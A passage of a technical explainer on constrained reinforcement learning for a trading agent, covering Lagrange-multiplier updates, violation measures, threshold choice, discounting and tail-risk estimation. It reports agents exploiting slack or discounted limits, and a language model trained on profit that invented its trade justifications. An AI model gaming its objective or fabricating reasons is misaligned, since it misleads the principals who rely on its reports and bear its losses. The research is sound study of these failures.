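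These limits can also apply at every moment, not just at the end. McMahan calls a limit on the running total an anytime constraint. Suppose the total is losses minus profits, and an agent loses 12 million in the first month but wins it back by the end of the quarter. It breaks an anytime constraint of 10 million, even though it would meet the same limit applied only at the end of the quarter. An anytime constraint suits a principal who would run out of cash before the agent recovered the loss.

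### Why not use a fixed penalty?

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from profit for every large loss. In the running example, the agent then sells insurance every quarter if the penalty is below about 2.67 million (0.08/0.03) and holds the book every quarter if it is higher. At exactly 2.67 million, all mixtures of the two score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose one third.

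*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a similar example outside reinforcement learning, in which every fixed penalty leads to one of two extremes and misses the best solution that meets the constraint. This principal, though, is better off missing the one-third policy, and any penalty above 2.67 million gives the right answer.

The stronger argument for a constraint is that people can understand its threshold. "At most one large loss in a hundred quarters" states how often large losses may happen, while the effect of a penalty depends on everything else in the objective. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 10 million, and the insurance premium later rises from 4 to 5 million. The mean profit from insurance increases to 3.08 million, and deterring the agent now requires a penalty of 36 million. An agent retrained with the old penalty would sell insurance every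 quarter, with a 3% chance of a crash each time. Under the constraint, it would still sell insurance one third of the time, which keeps the average chance at 1% per quarter.

OpenAI said of this approach in 2019, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs" (quoted in Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning*). During training, the algorithm finds how heavily to penalise violations, a weight known as the Lagrange multiplier. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of a heating system, where it is easier to set limits for comfort and minimise energy use than to combine comfort and energy use in one reward.

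Finding a suitable penalty by trial and error can also take a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

They also argue that a threshold makes designers more accountable. Lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, but raising the limit from one large loss in a hundred quarters to three plainly relaxes the requirement. They accept that a penalty may be more appropriate for a preference that the principal is willing to trade against other goals. This principal would therefore set a limit for losses that could end the business and leave ordinary losses, such as the book's 4 million, to the profit objective.

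## Training with Lagrange multipliers

To keep an agent within its loss budget, most training methods adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the penalty per unit of cost. They raise λ while the agent exceeds its budget and lower it while the agent stays below.

### Turning the constraint into a price

The Lagrangian combines profit and the constraint in one score for a policy π:

L(π, λ) = E(G) − λ(E(C) − d)

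The agent looks for the policy with the highest score at the current price. The training method looks for the price, zero or higher, at which that highest score is as low as possible:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

If a policy exceeds the threshold, its score falls without limit as λ rises, so only policies within the threshold can keep a good score.

In the running example, the threshold was 0.01 large losses per quarter. If the agent sells crash insurance with probability p and otherwise holds the diversified book, its score in millions is:

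L = 2 + 0.01λ + p(0.08 − 0.03λ)

The last bracket is zero at a critical price of about 2.67, the same as for a fixed penalty.

| Multiplier | Agent's best policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insurance every quarter | 2.08 |
| 1 | Insurance every quarter | 2.06 |
| 2.67 | The book, insurance or any mixture | 2.027 |
| 5 | The book every quarter | 2.05 |

The lowest score in the table, 2.027 million, equals the mean profit of the best policy under the constraint, which sells insurance one third of the time. Any difference between these two numbers would be a duality gap. In 2019 Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has none, so searching over multipliers leads to the right value. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, point out that this holds even though the Lagrangian lacks the concavity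 in the policy that such results usually require.

They also assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets the threshold by some margin. The best multiplier then can't exceed the profit lost by switching to that safer policy, divided by its margin. In the running example, switching to the book costs 0.0267 million and the margin is 0.01, so the bound is 2.67, and the best multiplier equals it.

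The guarantee covers the value of the best policy but doesn't identify the policy. With a multiplier of 2.67, a policy that always sells insurance breaks the constraint but gets the same score as the one-third mixture.

The result also covers all randomised policies, while a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network could choose only one fixed action in each state, the best policy within the budget would be the book, with a mean profit of 2 million. The lowest score in the table would still be 2.027 million, and no value of the multiplier would close the gap of 0.027 million.

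### Training in rounds

In practice, the method alternates between two updates. It trains the agent for a while on reward minus λ times cost, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It then measures the average cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the price moves.

Suppose η is 10, λ starts at zero, and the agent finds its best policy in every round. Selling insurance exceeds the threshold by 0.02, which raises λ by 0.2. Holding the book stays 0.01 below the threshold, which lowers λ by 0.1. The agent sells insurance for the first 14 rounds, until λ reaches 2.8. It then holds the book for two rounds, sells insurance for one, and repeats this cycle until training ends.

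After the first 14 rounds, the agent sells insurance exactly one third of the time, as the constraint allows, but each round's policy either always sells it or never does. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy therefore doesn't get the required mixture. Saving the policies from a full cycle and drawing one at random each quarter would reproduce it.

Ding and colleagues proposed a regularised Lagrangian in 2024 to try to make the last policy itself safe, according to *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025).

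The cycle requires a threshold above zero. If the threshold were zero, the multiplier could never fall, and the agent would permanently give up insurance once the multiplier passed 2.67.

### Violations that cancel out

Researchers measure violations during training in two ways. If Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy in round k, the measures are:

soft violation = max(0, Σ(Cₖ − d))

hard violation = Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

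The soft measure lets unused budget in one round make up for a violation in another. The hard measure counts only the violations.

After 314 rounds of the example, the agent has sold insurance in 114 rounds and held the book in 200. The hard violation is 114 × 0.02 = 2.28. The unused budget is 200 × 0.01 = 2, so the soft violation is 2.28 − 2 = 0.28, the same as after round 14. From then on, the hard violation grows by 0.02 each cycle while the soft violation stays below 0.3. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the soft violation is zero.

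The difference comes from how the multiplier is computed. As long as it hasn't been cut off at zero, the multiplier equals the step size times the running total of violations minus unused budget, here 10 × 0.28 = 2.8. An update that keeps the multiplier near 2.67 therefore keeps the soft violation small, but it does not limit the hard violation.

If the agent trains in a simulator, these violations cost nobody money, and only the final policy matters. If it learns by trading with real money and each round is one quarter, the expected number of crashes over the 114 rounds in which it sells insurance is 3.4, and the first would end this principal's business. The soft measure suits a firm that can survive each crash and cares about the long-run average.

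Zhou and colleagues designed an algorithm for each measure. Both algorithms are for environments whose dynamics have a simple hidden structure that the agent must learn. When they count the agent's exploratory actions, the bound on total violation after K rounds grows roughly as K^(3/4) for the soft measure and K^(7/8) for the hard one. With 10,000 times as many rounds, the bound on the average violation per round falls tenfold for the soft measure but only about threefold for the hard one. They stress that neither guarantee makes individual episodes safe during learning.

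### Damping the swings

A real agent changes its policy gradually, so it oscillates between book and insurance instead of jumping between them. While the agent sells insurance with probability p above one third, the multiplier keeps rising, even if the agent has already started to cut back. When p reaches one third, the multiplier is at its peak, so the agent keeps cutting back and ends up well below the budget. The multiplier then falls, and the process runs in reverse.

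Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this pattern in simulated robots, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They recognised it from control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors (integral control) tends to overshoot. Platt and Barr had earlier shown that the waves die out if the objective and the constraint curve in the right way. In the running example, both are straight lines in p, so nothing damps the waves.

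The remedy was to borrow the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering that adds two terms to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term, K_P, lowers the multiplier as soon as the violation starts to shrink. The derivative term, K_D, raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the threshold. In the running example, a proportional term is enough to make the oscillations die out, and a gradually learning agent settles on selling insurance one third of the time. Better training thus leads the agent more reliably to the gamble that the budget allows, even though this principal never wanted that gamble.

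In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the proportional term removed most of the swings at cost limits from 50 to 200. A larger step size in the standard update also removed them, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and lowered the robot's return. Across four tasks, Stooke and colleagues added up the violations during training without letting unused budget offset them, which is a strict measure. The proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of step sizes.

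The best multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. If profits in the running example are measured in thousands instead of millions, the best multiplier is 2,667 instead of 2.67. With the same step size, the agent would then sell insurance for more than 13,000 rounds before stopping, instead of 14. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence when λ is 1, whatever their units.

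### How the updates compare across tasks

PID updates became a common baseline, but they don't consistently beat the standard update. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues compared the two on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In four, a robot had to navigate around hazards, and in the rest it had to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit.

They first trained agents ten times with each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the average return against the average cost. The slope of such a curve is the extra return the agent gains per unit of extra cost. In the running example, the curve is a straight line from a profit of 2 million at zero cost to 2.08 million at a cost of 0.03, and its slope is 2.67, the critical price.

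The robots' curves had very different shapes. For a robot moving in a circle, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and then flattened, so allowing more cost beyond that point gained little. For a one-legged hopping robot, the curve was steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best multiplier therefore depended on both the task and the cost limit. Results also varied widely between runs with the same multiplier, so even a designer with such a curve could not rely on it to choose the right multiplier.

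Spoor and colleagues then compared three methods at two cost limits per task, for 16 cases in total. One method used a fixed multiplier chosen from the curves, another used the standard update, and the third used the PID update. The table shows, for each method, the number of cases in which its average cost at the end of training met the limit, and the number in which it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit.

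| Method | Met the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 9 | 2 |
| Standard update | 12 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 | 6 |

No method met the limit in the remaining case. The best-performing method often depended on the cost limit. In the navigation tasks, the standard update performed best in three of the four cases at a limit of 10, while PID performed best in three of the four at a limit of 25. PID could exceed the limit by a wide margin. In one task with a limit of 10, it ended with an average cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the standard update had a cost of 9.1 and a return of only 6.6.

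These counts make all three methods look safer than they are, because averaging over ten runs again lets runs under the limit offset runs over it. In a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, PID met the limit with an average cost of 24.9, but the standard deviation between runs was 8.4, so several of the ten agents probably exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, and other settings might have done better.

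### Newer updates

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, another technique from control engineering. The method estimates the disturbance to the cost from noise and policy changes, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It also replaces the fixed cost limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit.

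They tested the method with four learning algorithms on two tasks with simulated cars. The table shows how often the agents violated the limit during training for three of the eight combinations of algorithm and task.

| Task and algorithm | Standard | PID | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Pushing a box, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| Racing to a goal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

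The new method had the lowest violation rate in all eight combinations, but its rates still ranged from 29% to 71%. Much of the gain seems to come from the moving target. In a separate test on the racing task, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. This fits the formulas, because with a fixed target the new update has the same three terms as PID but weights them differently. A moving target permits some violations early in training by design, which may be unacceptable for an agent that learns with real money.

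Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the standard update but added a temporary surcharge whenever the agent exceeds the limit:

effective price = λ + α × violation / (slope of the cost)²

The slope is how fast the cost changes with the policy, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the surcharge. Where the slope is steep, a small change in policy is enough to return to safety, so the surcharge is smaller. In the running example, the slope with respect to p is 0.03. When α is 0.3, an agent that always sells insurance faces a surcharge of about 6.7 million, so it starts cutting back even if λ is still zero. The surcharge alone lowers p to 60%, and p falls the rest of the way as the multiplier rises.

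On nine robot tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster after a violation than both the standard and PID updates. In PointGoal, a navigation task, recovery took an average of 3.1 training epochs with CSPO, 7.1 with the standard update and 6.5 with PID. Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. Belouadah and colleagues counted about 123 violations for CSPO and 122 for the standard update with a four-legged robot, and 104 for CSPO and 83 for the standard update in a button-pressing task. With HalfCheetah, a running two-legged robot, CSPO and PID both met the limit, but CSPO's return was 2,008 and PID's was 2,798.

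Comparisons with PID also depend heavily on how researchers set up the baseline. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 25, PID had a return of 6.4 and an average cost of 25.1 in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, but a return of 24.7 and an average cost of 30.8 in Spoor and colleagues'. The two groups used different network sizes, training lengths and starting multipliers. A new method's lead over PID in one paper is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a carefully tuned PID update.

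Other researchers add a penalty on the squared violation, which turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, blame unstable training on the irregular shape of the ordinary Lagrangian and on poor cost estimates early in training. The squared term smooths that shape near the limit. In the running example, applying it to the expected cost raises the effective multiplier above 2.67 when the agent sells insurance more than one third of the time and lowers it below 2.67 when the agent sells less. At the right multiplier, the one-third mixture is then the only best policy instead of one of many.

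A single multiplier also penalizes violations at the same rate in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can make an agent too cautious in safe states and too bold in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so a trading agent could be penalized more heavily for risk in a volatile market than in a calm one. Their constraint allows no violation from any starting state, which in the running example would rule out insurance and leave the principal with the diversified book. However, their proof that training converges assumes that return is a concave function of the policy, which is not true in general. Their model also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, which is never true of a market.

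## Choosing the threshold

A well-tuned multiplier keeps an agent within its threshold even if the threshold is not what the principal meant. Suppose the principal says that large losses should be unlikely, and the designer picks 5%, a familiar figure in finance. As before, the cost is 1 in any quarter with a loss above 10 million. The table shows the best policy at this threshold and at stricter ones. Whenever the agent isn't selling crash insurance, it holds the diversified book.

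| Threshold per quarter | Quarters selling insurance | Mean profit (millions) | Chance of a crash loss in 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.000 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 2.003 | 2% |
| 1% | 33% | 2.027 | 18% |
| 3% | All | 2.080 | 46% |
| 5% | All | 2.080 | 46% |

The 5% threshold has no effect. Selling insurance causes a large loss in only 3% of quarters, so the agent sells it every quarter and stays well within its limit. Designers can detect a slack limit like this one by training an agent without the constraint and measuring how often it has a large loss, because any threshold above that rate has no effect.

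### A budget to be spent

A threshold below 3% restrains the agent, but the agent still takes as much risk as the threshold allows. Even at 0.1%, it sells insurance once in thirty quarters and earns an extra 2,700 a quarter on average.

If a more profitable policy lies outside the limit, the best policy within it takes as much risk as the limit allows. If a policy took less risk than that, the agent could raise its mean profit and still meet the limit by following the more profitable policy a small part of the time, so the original policy couldn't have been the best one.

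In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a task where performing better meant being less safe. With a safety budget of 40 per episode, the agents used between 37.6 and 38.4 on average, depending on the size of the penalty for exceeding it. When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the agent, it used much less and performed worse, which they describe as hedging its bets. That criticism is fair if the budget is an allowance the agent is meant to use, but a principal who said "lose no more than 40" might have preferred the more cautious agent.

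If a designer wants the agent to stay below the limit when it can, the objective must also include the cost. In the running example, a penalty of more than 2.67 million per large loss stops the gambling, and the threshold is then only a backstop.

### Averages and bad episodes

Sootla and colleagues also ran tests on Car Goal, a task in which a simulated car had to reach a goal next to a danger zone. The limit on the cost of an episode was 20. The table gives the mean cost and the 99% quantile, which is the cost that 99% of episodes don't exceed. A higher task score is better.

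| Method | Mean cost | 99% quantile | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Standard Lagrangian | 16.7 | 64 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Remaining budget in the state (Sauté) | 0.2 | 0 | 2.81 |

The standard Lagrangian method kept the average cost within the limit, but some episodes had costs more than three times the limit. The method had little to correct because the researchers had set the limit at the unconstrained agent's average cost. The table therefore shows that a slack limit on average cost does little to prevent bad episodes, but it provides less evidence about how the method would perform under a tight limit.

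The figures come from training data, whereas the paper's main results come from testing each saved policy on 100 episodes. By default, the other methods discounted costs, but Sauté did not. A 99% quantile of zero doesn't rule out violations. If at least 99% of episodes have zero cost and the mean is 0.22, the rest must average at least 22, which is above the limit.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports the same gap between averages and bad episodes in more recent experiments. It tested five standard algorithms on robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. One, CPO, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. The other four exceeded the limit even on average, so their bad episodes partly reflect poor training. On a different task, the paper's own method had a mean cost of 20, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204.

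How often an agent exceeds its budget is also not enough to choose a threshold, because the size of the excess matters too. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two agents that controlled a four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and the other in 36%, but the first went over by about twice as much each time, so their average excess across all episodes was the same.

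*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* points out that expected cost also doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. The paper therefore measures the longest unbroken run of costly steps. In one task with a cost limit of 5, one algorithm finished training with an average cost of 3.3, while two others finished at 7.0 and 9.4. But the first algorithm had the longest runs inside the forbidden area during training.

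A safety guarantee stated as a probability can obscure the fact that it covers only an average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a high-probability safety guarantee, but explains that it covers the expected cost of each policy the agent uses, not the cost of each episode. A principal could easily misread "safe with 95% probability" as a promise about next quarter.

### Postponed losses

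Discounting lets an agent meet a limit by delaying its losses. Suppose the limit on discounted losses is 5 million per episode and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. A guaranteed loss of 60 million today breaks the limit, but the same loss 250 steps later (about a year if each step is a trading day) meets it, because it counts as 60 × 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 4.9 million.

Discounting shrinks the loss in the profit objective too. If someone offers the agent 10 million today in return for 60 million in 250 trading days, the agent discounts the repayment to 4.9 million and values the deal at 10 − 4.9 = 5.1 million. It accepts, although the deal leaves the principal 50 million poorer.

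Heavier discounting can even make an endless cost look acceptable. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent can reach a goal through steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no cost afterwards, or it can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 11.4 for the first option and 10 for the second, so the agent never goes to the goal.

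One remedy is to discount costs less than profits. The standard formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe allows this because it gives costs their own discount factor. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) instead trains the agent on a discounted penalty, which is easier to learn from, but adjusts the multiplier according to the original constraint. If that constraint is undiscounted, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the agent accepts the 60 million deal, and the agent refuses the deal once the multiplier passes about 1.06.

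A designer who keeps the discount can tighten the limit. To guarantee that undiscounted losses stay within 5 over 250 steps, the designer must treat every loss as if it came at the last step, which lowers the limit to about 0.4. The agent then can't risk losing even half a million today. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar correction to turn a discounted limit into a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and acknowledges that the correction makes the constraint more conservative.

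### Carrying the remaining budget

Sauté adds the unspent part of the budget to the agent's state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. Suppose the agent may lose 10 million over four quarters, and later profits don't refill the budget. It can't sell insurance, because a single crash would exceed the limit. It holds the diversified book until it has lost money twice, which leaves 2 million of the budget, and then buys bonds. Its mean profit is 7.25 million, compared with 8 million for always holding the book. An agent that couldn't observe its losses could hold the book in only two quarters and would earn 6 million on average.

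The principal can also change the budget without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on random budgets between 5 and 100, and these agents kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only on a budget of 60.

This method still lets the agent use the limit as an allowance for losses. If the agent reaches the last quarter with the full 10 million still available, it will take any gamble that has a higher mean than the book and can't lose more than 10 million. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues also track the accumulated cost and penalise only the episodes that exceed the limit. They proved that, at the same penalty rate, their agent incurs at least as much cost in compliant episodes as a Lagrangian agent, which is penalised for every unit of cost.

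Dividing the budget over time keeps the agent from taking excessive risks late in the period. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit for each step from the remaining budget and time. With an equal split, the trading agent could lose only 2.5 million in the first quarter, so it would buy bonds for two quarters before the limit allowed it to take on the book, and its mean profit would fall to 6 million.

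Adding the budget to the state doesn't always work. Tetteh and Fleming tried it, along with several constraints aimed at the worst episodes, on a navigation task with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the agents' returns fell towards zero, but their worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. Sootla and colleagues had used a fixed danger zone, partly to avoid unsolvable layouts. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, agents controlled their worst episodes only in tasks where they could reliably be both safe and successful. The diversified book gives the trading agent a way to be both, but a real market may not.

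### Limits on every action or episode

A designer can also stop the agent from averaging safe choices with dangerous ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies limits on the mean cost of each action, so low costs at one step can't offset high costs at another. With a threshold of 1% per quarter, every sale of insurance breaks such a limit, even if the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to sell. A 5% threshold would still allow the sales.

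*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) applies a similar limit to the expected future violations in every situation the agent can reach, including rare ones. In experiments, an approximate version reduced a walking robot's collisions by 33% and at least halved violations in a driving simulator, without much loss of reward.

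Limiting the largest cost in an episode is stricter still. However, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a strict limit on the peak is hard to evaluate and can be too pessimistic, so it limits the expected peak, which averages over episodes again. Over a single quarter, the expected peak loss is the same as the expected loss, which wrongly ranks insurance as safer than the book.

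Limiting the total cost of every episode avoids this but can lower the average reward. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two routes each earn 8 and cost 5, a third earns 3 and costs 3, and the limit is 4. If every episode must stay within the limit, the agent always takes the third route and earns 3. If only the average must, it can take a costlier route half the time and earn 5.5 on average. Jiang and colleagues consider the per-episode limit too conservative, but it is the right choice for a principal who would be ruined by a cost of 5.

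The strictest version of the constraint applies at every moment. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) showed that the agent then needs to track its accumulated cost but does not need to randomise its actions. The paper's algorithms are efficient for small problems if costs have limited precision, for example if the agent counts losses in whole millions.

### Tightening the limit during training

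A strict limit can prevent an agent from discovering a good policy that meets it. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) gives the example of an agent that must cross five squares of cold river and may enter at most five such squares. Two standard algorithms trained with this limit learned to stay at the start. Both learned to cross when the limit started looser and was gradually tightened during training.

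A schedule that gradually lowers the cost limit permits more harm early in training, as does the moving cost target in the ADRC method. If the limit falls steadily from 25 to 5 over 1,000 episodes, the total permitted cost is about 15,000, compared with 5,000 if the limit is 5 throughout.

Lowering the threshold during training can also lead the agent to learn a policy that it must later unlearn. If the threshold on large losses falls steadily from 5% to zero, for example, selling insurance every quarter remains the best policy for the first 40% of training and then violates the constraint. Starting at 2.5% would at least rule out that policy from the beginning.

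Some designers train to a stricter limit than they need. Tetteh and Fleming trained two Lagrangian algorithms on two robot tasks with internal limits of 10 and 5, when the real limit was 25. In three of the four combinations of algorithm and task, at least one of the stricter limits brought the average of the worst 10% of episodes within 25. Each result came from a single training run, and one of the successful agents earned much less reward than the researchers' own method.

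### Starting from the capital at risk

Principals often know how much they can afford to lose. Suppose this principal's business would fail after losing 20 million. The designer can set 20 million as a single loss budget for all episodes, carrying whatever remains from one episode to the next. The agent then can't sell insurance, and it must switch from the book to bonds after five losses unless the principal adds capital.

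If the principal accepts a 1% chance of failure over five years, the designer must spread that chance over twenty quarters, which gives a threshold of about 0.05% per quarter. The agent would still sell insurance in one quarter out of sixty, for an extra 1,300 a quarter on average. A threshold based on capital is easier to justify, but the agent will still take all the risk the threshold allows.

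### When no policy can meet the limit

The available capital may be too small for any strategy to be safe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate the smallest budget with which an agent can act safely. If the trading agent had to hold the book for four quarters, it would need 16 million.

An infeasible limit can push a Lagrangian agent towards the worst choice. Suppose bonds aren't available and the designer forbids any loss above 3 million. The book breaks this limit in half of all quarters, and insurance breaks it in 3%. No policy can meet the limit, so the multiplier rises without end. The agent sells insurance every quarter because that breaks the limit least often.

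The theory behind Lagrangian training assumes Slater's condition, which excludes such cases. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) notes that when the threshold is uncertain, a policy that strictly meets the most pessimistic estimate meets every possible threshold. A designer can check feasibility before training by ignoring profit and finding the lowest cost any policy can achieve.

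The agent also needs a reason to keep losses down after it breaks the limit. Sauté applies the same penalty at every step once the budget is gone, so losing another 50 million doesn't increase the penalty. Jiang and colleagues' penalty grows with each further unit of cost, so the agent still has an incentive to lose less.

The designer can usually make a trading agent's loss limit feasible by allowing the agent to hold cash. This works only if the agent starts without risky positions, because an agent that has already sold crash insurance may not be able to buy it back before a crash.

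## Rare losses and errors in the estimated tail

A well-chosen threshold protects the principal only if the agent estimates its losses accurately. No agent knows the true distribution of its returns, so it relies on past records, a simulator or a trained network, all of which contain errors. When the agent compares many strategies, these errors tend to favor the ones whose risk is underestimated.

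Suppose an agent has 20-quarter records for 50 strategies, all of which sell crash insurance, each against a different, independent crash. Each record has a 54% chance of showing no crash, so about 27 of them will show none. An agent that picks the best record will almost certainly pick one of those. It then expects a profit of 4 million a quarter, but the true average is 2.08 million. With 20 quarters of data, the estimated 5% CVaR is the result of the worst quarter, so the agent also estimates the CVaR as a profit of 4 million, when the true figure is a loss of 34.4 million.

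The strategy therefore satisfies the earlier CVaR limit of −5 million. A diversified book can beat the strategy's record only if it gains in at least 14 of the 20 quarters, which has a probability of about 6%. Longer records help only slowly, since after 100 quarters (25 years) there is still a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 strategies has never crashed.

### Too few losses to learn from

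At a 5% tail level, only one observation in twenty falls in the tail. This shortage also slows CVaR training. *Minimizing Shortfall* (2011) notes that the shortage makes expected shortfall harder to estimate than volatility, because much of the data only helps identify the largest losses.

*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (2015) studied estimation error in a very simple case where all assets had independent, normally distributed returns with the same mean and variance, so the correct portfolio held equal amounts of each. *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall* (2015), a shorter account of this work, concludes that the number of observations must exceed the number of assets by "several factors of ten", which is hardly possible for a large portfolio.

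With too few observations, the optimisation problem has no solution. If asset A happens to beat asset B in every observation, buying A and selling B short looks like a sure profit. The optimiser can then enlarge the position without limit, so an agent that makes this error takes too much risk.

Noisy profits can also mislead language models. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to pick Chinese shares from daily news. The reward was the portfolio's ten-day return minus that of a market index. They trained on one year of data and tested on the next four months, averaging the results over five runs. They also tested the model on American shares, which it had not trained on.

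| Strategy | Return, China | Largest drawdown, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 4.2% | – | 10.4% |
| Model before training | 32.6% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Trained on profit | 37.6% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| Trained on profit and reasoning | 37.8% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 15.3% |

Training on profit raised the model's return on Chinese shares, but the model made up far more of its justifications and did worse on American shares than before training. Sun and colleagues think it memorised shares that had done well in the training year. The American results are weak evidence because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

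As a remedy, they used another language model to score how well the evidence supported each decision. For comparison, they also trained a model on the return multiplied by this score. Its decisions scored lower on losing trades (0.58) than on profitable ones (0.71), which reduced the penalties for its losses. Their own formula multiplies a gain by 0.5 if the decision is unsupported and by 1.5 if it is supported. It multiplies a loss by 2 if the decision is unsupported and by 1 if it is supported.

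This almost eliminated the invented justifications but did not make the agent more careful with money. The formula gives supported gains more weight than supported losses, which favours volatile trades. This bias may not explain the deeper drawdown, because a version without it had nearly the same drawdown. Rewarding luck as skill tends to make an agent reckless, but four months of rising prices can't show how much this agent would lose in a crash.

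### A wrong model of the market

A simulator can generate as many crashes as the designer wants, but their frequency and size come from the designer's model. If the modelled probability of a crash, p, is below 5%, the 5% CVaR of crash insurance is 4 − 1,280p million. An error of one percentage point in p changes the mean profit by 0.64 million but the CVaR by 12.8 million.

If the simulator puts the crash probability at 0.7% or less, selling insurance satisfies the CVaR limit of −5 million, and the agent sells it every quarter no matter how many episodes it trains on. If the simulator instead overstated the diversified book's loss as 6 million, the limit would rule out the book and leave the agent with bonds, at a cost of 1 million a quarter.

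Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, studied an investor who ignores price jumps and follows the plan that Basak and Shapiro derived for a market without them. In such a market, the plan leaves uninsured only the 1% of states where insurance is most expensive. Prices actually jump once a year on average, but protection is priced as if they jumped 1.5 times a year. This premium makes states with several jumps expensive to insure, so the plan leaves many more states uninsured.

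With the paper's parameters, the probability of ending below the floor is about 4.5% instead of 1%, or about 7.4% if the cost of protection implies two jumps a year. The 1% limit holds if jumps carry no premium. A limit on expected losses fails in the same way, so a better risk measure doesn't make up for a wrong model. Even models fitted to real data can give conflicting results, as the two that Armstrong and Brigo used for index options did.

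### Critics that misjudge rare costs

Many agents use a critic, a neural network that predicts the future reward or cost of each action. If the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, it tends to pick one whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both cost 3, and each prediction is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The lower of the two predictions averages 2.5. A critic also learns from its own predictions about later steps, so the error spreads to its predictions for earlier steps.

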